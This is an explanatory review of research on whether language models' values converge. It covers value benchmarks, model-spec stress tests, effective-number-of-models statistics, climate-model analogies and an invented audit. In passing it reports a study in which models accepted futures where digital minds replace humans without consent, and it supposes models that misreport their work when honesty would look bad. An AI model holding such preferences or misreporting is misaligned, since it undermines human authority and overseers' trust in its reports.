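*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme agreement so far. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 write possible responses, each meant to express one of Schwartz's ten values. This produced 15,000 questions with four options each, which five models from American companies and five from Chinese companies answered. The researchers then counted how often each model chose each value. For every pair of models, these counts had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00.

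The average profile of 47 American participants also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models. If the test gives almost the same result for ten models and the average participant, the result may depend more on the options than on who is choosing. Options written to express benevolence often sound like good advice, while those written to express power may sound selfish, so anyone who usually picks the sensible option will end up with roughly the same profile.

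Correlations between pairs of individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues contrast this range with the models' uniformity, but each person answered only about 107 questions, while most of the models answered all 15,000. Chance alone would shift a person's score for a typical value by about three percentage points. If the true scores for the ten values also vary by about three points, two people with identical values would have an average correlation of only about 0.52, compared with about 0.99 for two models with identical values. Noise can't easily explain a correlation of −0.79, so people's values do vary, but the comparison exaggerates how much more people vary than models do.

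Reducing thousands of answers to ten numbers also hides disagreement. Suppose model A chooses the caring option in one dilemma and the cautious option in another, and model B does the reverse. They disagree both times, but their profiles are identical. Correlation also ignores how strong a preference is. A model that chooses benevolence 12% of the time and power 8% of the time could correlate perfectly with one that chooses them 20% and 0% of the time. A more informative test would count how often two models choose the same option in the same dilemma and compare that with how often two people do.

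The models' answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted their choices in the dilemmas poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and acting, although choosing an option in a written dilemma is not acting. The 0.32 is also very uncertain. A correlation of that size based on ten values has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, and averaging over ten models this similar hardly narrows it.

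### Evidence that models differ

*Value Portrait* found that most of its 44 models favoured benevolence, security and self-direction over power, achievement and tradition. It also reports that larger models show more variability. This refers to differences among a single model's ten value scores, not differences between models, so it isn't evidence against convergence. Small models gave about the same score to every value. If their profiles are nearly flat, random noise will have a large effect on how they correlate, so the variability finding supports the idea that some convergence with scale comes from clearer measurements.

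Other studies find differences between models. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire about concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models differed from one another and from a representative sample of people in which concerns they relied on, and the differences grew as models became more capable. Tunguz, an investor, describes a test in which The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey, a questionnaire used in about 100 countries. On a map of the results, most models fell in the half that represents individualism and self-expression, but they were far apart within it. Whether they count as similar depends on whether they are compared with all of humanity or with each other.

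The same problem affects the largest study. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and compared the results with survey answers from about 95,000 people. They conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow set of values at the edge of the human range. Of the 12 commercial models they describe in detail, nine came closest to the same human type, which makes up about 10% of people. But six of those nine are versions of OpenAI's GPT, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Google's and ByteDance's models matched a different type, and Anthropic's two models were split.

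Some leading models are also far apart from each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 units from the average human profile and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was 0.536. Even if they differ from it in the same direction, the two models must be at least 0.97 units apart, nearly twice the average human-to-human distance of 0.527.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning made each model's answers more consistent, but it moved Qwen almost directly towards the human average and early Llama models in a quite different direction. If tuning alone explained why models agree, we would expect it to move them in the same direction.

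### Stress tests of behaviour specifications

Developers write down how they want their models to behave, in documents called specifications or constitutions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. In one, a manager asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly in favour).

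The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests, or about 23%. In a count of the values each model expressed, ethical responsibility appeared more often in Claude models, emotional depth in Gemini and Grok, and efficiency in OpenAI's models. For some other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same developer varied widely.

These figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. They also counted values only for about 44,000 requests that produced high disagreement. Five of the 12 models were Claude and five were from OpenAI, so requests on which those two families took opposite sides were especially likely to be included. This selection probably exaggerates the gap between developers. But it doesn't explain why each family keeps favouring the same values, so the differences in character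 are probably real.

*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* used the same data to rank each model's values. Respect for copyright ranked very high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not for Grok 4. The rankings only sometimes predicted what models did on new requests unrelated to safety.

### Shared inputs that carry values

Pretraining is the most obvious source of shared values, since most developers rely heavily on English text from the web. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this tilts models towards the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies. But several other inputs may affect models' values more than their factual knowledge.

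One is the set of example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (2025) finds that this stage largely sets a model's values and that preference training then changes them little. The researchers attribute the small change to the preference data. In two standard public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, they find that the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style and length and seldom in the values they express. If so, two developers who both use UltraFeedback may end up with models that sound alike, but the dataset would do little to make the models' values alike. Companies' private datasets might contain stronger contrasts in values.

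Conversations with existing assistants are another likely source. Public collections such as ShareGPT, which contains users' conversations with GPT models, include many examples of an assistant giving advice, declining requests and staying neutral on politics. A developer who fine-tunes a model on these conversations passes on the original company's decisions about how an assistant should behave in such situations, as in other kinds of distillation.

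Published specifications could spread values more directly. Developers use them to train models, for example by having a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a list of principles. When Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote their study in 2025, OpenAI's was the only detailed public specification, so any rival could have borrowed from it. Developers may also draw on the same older documents, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which some constitutions use.

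Models with the same specification can still behave differently. The five OpenAI models in the stress test shared one, yet they disagreed strongly with one another on over 26,000 requests. Three models that judged whether answers complied with the specification agreed only moderately with each other. A shared specification therefore better explains agreement on points it states clearly, such as not telling people how to vote, than agreement on difficult trade-offs.

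Rival models could also have the same values because their developers used similar rating instructions or the same data vendors. Developers rarely publish their full rating guidelines or name their suppliers, so outsiders can't tell how much these overlap. To test whether the guidelines or the raters have more influence, an experimenter could have two separate groups of raters follow one set of guidelines, have one group follow two different sets, and train a copy of the same base model on each set of ratings.

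Researchers disagree about which input matters most. Mazeika et al. favour pretraining data, while Han et al. and Huang et al. favour later training. Measuring the same values in base models would help decide between these views.

### The argument from reasoning to common values

Models might also converge because capable reasoners tend to reach the same values. We don't suspect copying when two mathematicians prove the same theorem, because the theorem is true and both can reason. If some moral views are better supported than others, good reasoners should find them too. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* that the best versions of three rival moral theories lead to the same principles, and compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain.

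The argument doesn't require moral facts to exist. A reasoner who tries to treat similar cases alike will find it hard to justify caring about one stranger and not another, which pushes them towards impartiality. A reasoner who has to cooperate with many others will find that honesty and fairness usually benefit them. These pressures would act on models from any company, and should act more strongly on more capable ones.

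Some evidence fits the claim that models' values have converged. Models' utilities become more similar with scale, and American and Chinese models give similar advice. In the study by Ajayi and colleagues, turning on reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more coherent. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 models in six languages and found that their moral judgements varied a lot between languages but their reasoning varied much less. The researchers found little word-for-word overlap between languages in the training data, and they conclude that similar moral ideas can emerge from different training text.

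A search for matching wording can't rule out shared sources, because a Hindi passage and its Spanish translation have almost no wording in common. The model may also be applying ideas it learned from English, whatever language it is responding in.

The argument itself also faces an old objection from David Hume, who held that reason can tell us how to get what we want but not what to want. A perfectly consistent reasoner could still be selfish, so greater coherence would not by itself make two models' values converge.

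Imitation explains the same evidence more simply. Most text that discusses cruelty condemns it, so a model that learned to predict text will condemn it too, and a larger model will do so more reliably. Value Compass Benchmarks, a public comparison of models' values, reports that models rank Schwartz's values in much the same order as people across cultures do. Imitation would produce this match, but if reasoning leads to common values, people may have reasoned their way to the same order. Agreement on popular values is highly probable under both explanations, so it doesn't favour either.

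### Observations that would separate the accounts

| Observation | Imitating shared text | Similar tuning | Reasoning to common values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models agree on a view that most relevant training text opposes | Unlikely | Likely if developers tuned for that view | Likely on some questions |
| Base models already agree | Likely | Unlikely | Likely only if they reason well |
| Agreement survives tuning towards different targets | Possible | Unlikely | Likely |
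| Agreement survives training on text from separate cultures | Likely only where the cultures agree | Likely if the tuning stays the same | Likely |
| Reasoning for longer brings models with different values closer together | No reason to expect it | Possible, if developers trained the reasoning alike | Likely |

When models agree on questions that divide the training text, their agreement is more informative than agreement on popular views, but it can still come from imitation if training pushes each model towards the more common answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas and found that models matched human judgements only where people largely agreed. Exaggerating the majority view would produce this pattern, because a model that always sides with the majority is off by two percentage points when 98% of people agree and by 45 points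 when 55% do.

Agreement on an unpopular view would be better evidence against imitation than agreement on a popular one. *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) may contain an example. In a small exploratory test, models from several families were fairly accepting of futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even when the humans had not chosen it. Most people would probably object, but the models may have learned about this subject mainly from a small group of writers who are unusually open to the idea. Researchers would therefore need to check the relevant training text as well as public opinion. The same models disagreed more sharply about human authority over AI and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. A model trained only on historical text could provide clearer evidence if it rejected a practice that nearly all its sources defended.

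Developers in different countries already tune their models towards different targets, although not in a controlled way. Companies in China, for example, must follow content rules on political subjects. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, and some Chinese models still criticised the government. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Its agreement with Western models on that question seems to have persisted despite some pressure to answer differently. However, we don't know how hard its developer tried to change the answer, and the model could have learned it from Western text or from another assistant's outputs.

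A controlled test would tune copies of one base model towards opposing values, then measure whether they drift back towards the same position on questions the tuning didn't cover. Mazeika and colleagues ran half of this test when they tuned a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's political bias fell, including in new scenarios, which suggests that a model's values can follow whatever target its developers set. Repeating the experiment with an assembly that held the opposite views would show whether some values are hard to change in either direction.

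The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. Han and colleagues found that reasoning models scored higher on benevolence than other GPT models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised hedonism and achievement the most, and that the direction of the shift depended on how developers had tuned the model. If reasoning led to common values, models that started with different values should become more alike as they reasoned. To test this, researchers could tune copies of a model to hold different values, let each reason for longer, and measure whether their values become more similar.

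All of these tests should examine what the models do as well as what they say. Two models that both say they value honesty might behave differently when an honest report would make their own work look bad. If they behave the same way across many tasks, and their stated choices predict that behaviour, the evidence is stronger that they share a value and not just a way of answering questions. They could still have learned that value from the same source, so comparing behaviour can't replace the tests that change the models' training.

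## Weighing the evidence and stating a conclusion

Tests of answers, weights, documents and retraining examine different things, so their results must be combined carefully. It helps to first estimate how much evidence the models' agreement provides, because this doesn't require knowing why they agree.

### The effective number of models

Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, each model's error has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation r. The average of their errors then has variance

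σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

This comes from adding n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then dividing by n². The average of m fully independent models would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation r is 0, every model counts in full, and if r is 1, they all count as one. As the number of models n grows, the effective number of independent models m approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand models would count as fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

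*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the formula to nine models used as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine count as 2.18 independent judges. Panels of five count as 1.96 on average, so the last four judges add very little.

The formula assumes every pair of models is equally correlated. When the correlations differ, the average r still gives the right variance for a simple average of the models, but a different weighting may make better use of the panel. For example, a panel might contain four fine-tuned versions of one model, with correlations of 0.9 between them, and a fifth model whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The average correlation is 0.54, so the five count as 1.6 independent models. If a researcher averages the four related models first, then weights that average and the fifth model equally, the panel counts as 2.1.

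The number also depends on what the panel is for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three language tasks in which many people had labelled each item. The models counted as about two when judged only on whether they matched the most common human label, and as 2.3 to 3.8 when judged on how closely their votes reproduced the full spread of human labels. A measure of how varied their errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5.

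### Three forecasters that count as 1.2

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77. Using that average, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 models. Spiro estimates roughly 1.3.

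The models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions (27%) on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so they don't explain the result. However, this check can't find questions whose answers had leaked to only one or two of the models.

A bigger difficulty is that every model's error is calculated from the same outcome, so even independent models can have correlated errors. Climate scientists have the same problem when they compare models with a single record of the weather. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) describes work suggesting that independent models should have an error correlation of 0.5 in that case.

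The correlation between models' errors could be even higher for forecasts. Suppose a set of events each has an 80% chance of happening, and each model's forecast misses that figure by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcomes add 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the variance of every model's error, and each model's own mistakes add 0.2² = 0.04. The correlation between two models' errors is then 0.16/0.20, or 0.8, although their own mistakes are unrelated. Three perfect forecasters would count as one, because their forecasts, and therefore their errors, would be identical.

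Spiro's data suggest that chance events aren't the whole explanation. The Metaculus community's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half the models' error. If the community had the same information as the models, unpredictable outcomes could produce a correlation of at most about 0.5. But people on Metaculus could follow the news while a question was open, so the limit for the models may be higher.

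The figure of 1.2 is still a fair guide to how little someone gains by averaging these three forecasts. It is much weaker evidence about why the models err together. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architecture as causes, but does not try to separate them.

### Pairs of models are not separate data points

Studies of agreement often report results for hundreds of pairs of models. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, which form 703 pairs. Each model belongs to 37 of those pairs, so an analysis that treats them as 703 independent observations will make its results look far more precise than they are.

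Tieman and Markou avoided this by resampling whole models. They drew 38 models at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result from the pairs among those models. They did this 2,000 times and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

This corrects for pairs that share a model, but it still treats two successive versions of GPT as unrelated. Linguists call a similar difficulty Galton's problem, which arises because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. For example, Jäger (2026) notes in *Computational Typology* that languages with more speakers seem to have more distinct sounds, but that within each large region of the world the trend is weak and sometimes reversed. Much of the overall pattern may come from a few groups of related or neighbouring languages.

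One correction is to include the languages' family tree in the statistical model, so that it predicts more similarity between languages that split more recently. A similar analysis of language models would predict some agreement between two assistants built on Llama 3.1, and would count only agreement beyond that as new evidence. A simpler option is to resample whole families instead of single models. Neither method is perfect, because a teacher model or a popular dataset can connect separate families, much as neighbouring languages borrow from each other.

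### How climate scientists handled related models

Climate projections usually combine results from many models, and research centres often share code. Knutti and colleagues, in *Climate model genealogy* (2013), found that most models in a new collection were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some had also exchanged code with other models. They argued that this complicates the interpretation of combined results but "largely goes unnoticed". According to Abramowitz and colleagues, Knutti's team built a family tree by grouping models with similar temperature and rainfall patterns, and the groups largely matched what was known about which models shared components. The tree showed that the models were related, but it did not show how to correct for that relatedness.

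*On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) estimated how many independent models a set of 24 was equivalent to by comparing their errors on 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature. After removing the error common to all the models, it found the equivalent of about 7.5 or 9, depending on the method. The method that gave 7.5 gave only three to four when the common error was left in. The models in each of the nine most strongly correlated pairs came from the same centre or shared code, but models from different centres also resembled each other.

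The same choice arises with language models. A baseline estimated from other models' answers leaves out the errors those models share, so it would overstate how many independent models there are.

Later, Kuma et al. (2023), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, sorted climate models into 12 main families by the history of their code and gave related models less weight. This partly reconciled two generations of models that had disagreed about how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. A researcher could treat Parikh's panel of 105 language models in the same way, giving each of its sixteen versions of GPT a sixteenth of a vote. This would be crude, because it assumes that models in a family are identical and that families are independent.

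Abramowitz and colleagues add that good models should agree where observations determine the answer, so independence matters mainly where the evidence leaves room for error. The same caution applies to language models.

### Predicting shared errors without explaining them

Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which models would fail together without looking at their test answers. They collected repeated answers from their 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, and used file compression to measure how differently the models write. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

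(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately, and to 700 bytes together. The distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If the answers shared more phrases and sentence patterns, the joined file would be smaller and the distance lower. Length and the mix of characters also affect the result, so the researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling each answer's characters and removed the part of the distance that was predictable from the shuffled texts.

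They then compared this measure with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, adjusted for chance. Models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers. After controlling for the models' accuracy and for similarity in meaning, the average partial correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but weak, explaining about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. It weakened further, to −0.128 and −0.106, when two stronger embedding models were used to measure meaning.

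The measure was still useful for choosing panels. Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most varied for each benchmark. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about 10% fewer than the 12.7 from groups of similar ability.

The result doesn't show why some models fail together, because a shared teacher, shared weights or shared documents could each affect both their writing and their mistakes. Tieman and Markou say their measure can reflect weights, later training, prompts or sampling settings. Knowing which of these is responsible is necessary for making a claim about training data, but not for choosing a panel.

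### Four models and 300 writing systems

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, goes further and infers a cause. Fukui asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 items. In 137 of these, they said a script had a feature that, according to the answer key, it lacked. Since four companies developed the models separately, Fukui concludes that the bias lies in the web text they all learned from, which reflects the history of colonial empires.

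The models clearly fail together more often than independent models would. Each was right on 75% to 82% of items, so independent errors spread evenly over the questions would produce only five or six unanimous errors. Some questions were much harder than others, but that doesn't explain the excess. The hardest asked whether a script is used for religion, and the models averaged 52% accuracy on it. Independent errors would produce at most about 16 unanimous errors on that question, and Fukui found 75.

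Fukui also reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between the models' patterns of error. These are weaker evidence because each compares only ten numbers, one per question. Fukui first adjusted each model's error rates by subtracting the rates expected from guessing. Those expected rates depend only on the answer key, so they are the same for all four models. Subtracting the same numbers from every model can by itself raise the correlations, and Fukui notes that they were lower without this step.

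The larger problem is that several other causes could produce the shared errors.

| Rival explanation | What Fukui checked | Could it still explain the errors? |
|---|---|---|
| A quirk of one model | Tested models from four companies | No |
| One disputed question | Removed the religion question, leaving 97 unanimous errors | Only some of them |
| Mistakes in the answer key | Compared human and AI coding for 40 scripts | Yes, for some |
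| A shared teacher model | Not tested | Yes |
| Similar tuning, such as a habit of answering "yes" | Not tested | Yes |
| The same sensible guess about an unfamiliar script | Not tested | Yes |

The answer key is the most immediate concern. It marks the models wrong for saying that Arabic uses diacritics, although Arabic has marks for short vowels, and for saying that Egyptian hieratic runs from right to left, which is how scribes normally wrote it. Fukui acknowledges that coders could reasonably disagree about religious use, since people copied Buddhist texts in the Mongolian and Manchu scripts. The models may agree on items like these because they are right. Claude, one of the four models tested, also helped to code the database behind the key.

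Shared web text is still a plausible cause of the remaining errors, but Fukui did not search any training data, and the models' developers have not published theirs. A stronger study would have specialists correct the answer key, then ask non-specialists the same questions to see whether they make the same guesses as the models. It could also test an open model such as OLMo and search its training text for the mistaken claims. The current evidence supports the conclusion that these four models share errors, but does not establish where those errors came from.

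### Five conclusions and the evidence they need

Most overstatements in this field come from using evidence for one conclusion to support a stronger one.

| Conclusion | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The models agree more than chance | A score above a baseline that allows for accuracy, hard questions and tempting answers; a checked answer key; an interval that allows for related models |
| These two models have something in common that most others lack | Agreement above a baseline estimated from many other models |
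| These models share this input | Reliable records, matching weights, or a test with a known false-alarm rate for models of this kind |
| This input contributes to their agreement | Agreement falls when researchers retrain without the input, compared with retraining that keeps it, across several random seeds |
| The models would agree without this input | Agreement stays above the baseline after researchers remove or replace the input, in an experiment large enough to detect a fall |

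Models can share an input that does not cause their agreement. The last two conclusions can both be true, since removing an input may reduce agreement without ending it. Only the last is genuine convergence, and failing to find a shared input is not enough to support it. What replaces a removed input also matters, because swapping a teacher model's answers for those of another model that learned from it would leave much of the original influence in place.

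Several weaker tests don't always combine into a stronger one. Multiplying their likelihood ratios is valid only if, under each possible cause, one test's result doesn't help predict another's. A fingerprint based on wording and a count of shared mistakes both use the models' outputs, so two ratios of 10 may combine to much less than 100.

### An invented audit

Suppose a hospital uses two open-weight assistants, Alder and Birch, from different companies to check each other's answers about medicines. Staff notice that the two often make the same mistakes. Before running any tests, an auditor lists shared weights, a shared teacher model and shared training documents as possible causes. Both developers have published their training data.

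| Test | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask both models 2,000 new four-option questions | Each is wrong on 400 and both are wrong on 200; independence predicts 80 | The error correlation is 0.375, so the two count as 1.45 models |
| Compare their wrong answers | They match on 130 of the 200 (65%); other models' answers predict 45% | Tempting options don't explain all the matches |
| Compare their weights | p = 0.40 | No sign that one was built from the other |
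| Test each model for a teacher | Both point to a third model, Cedar, with p below 0.01 | Both probably learned from Cedar or something close to it |
| Search both training sets for the wrong answers | Pages give 22% of the wrong answers they share and 20% of those they don't | Almost no evidence that shared pages are the cause |
| Retrain Birch with its original fine-tuning data, five times | They match on 63% to 67% | Retraining alone changes little |
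| Retrain Birch with people's answers in place of Cedar's, five times | They match on 49% to 53% | Cedar's answers contributed to the agreement |

The first two rows show that the assistants agree on 1,530 questions and are both wrong on 130 of those, or 8.5%. Independent models with the same accuracy and the same tempting options would both be wrong on 2.7% of the questions they agreed on.

Replacing Cedar's answers reduced the matches from an average of 65% to 51%, removing 14 of the 20 points above the baseline. The remaining six points could be due to chance, because the standard error is 3.5 points with about 200 questions that both models get wrong. Retraining Birch more times on the same questions wouldn't reduce that error. The baseline may also be too high, because some of the other models may have learned from Cedar too.

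The auditor could then write: "When Alder and Birch are both wrong about a medicine, they give the same wrong answer 65% of the time, compared with the 45% we'd expect from other models. Most of this 20-point difference depends on Cedar's answers in Birch's fine-tuning data. We found no sign of shared weights, and we can't tell whether any of the difference would remain without Cedar." The evidence wouldn't support saying that Birch copied Alder or that the two converged independently.

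If the matches had instead stayed near 65% after the replacement, the auditor could conclude that the two models would make the same mistakes without Cedar's answers in Birch's fine-tuning data. Shared documents, including web pages that Cedar had helped write, could still explain the matches. Testing that would require changing Birch's pretraining data.
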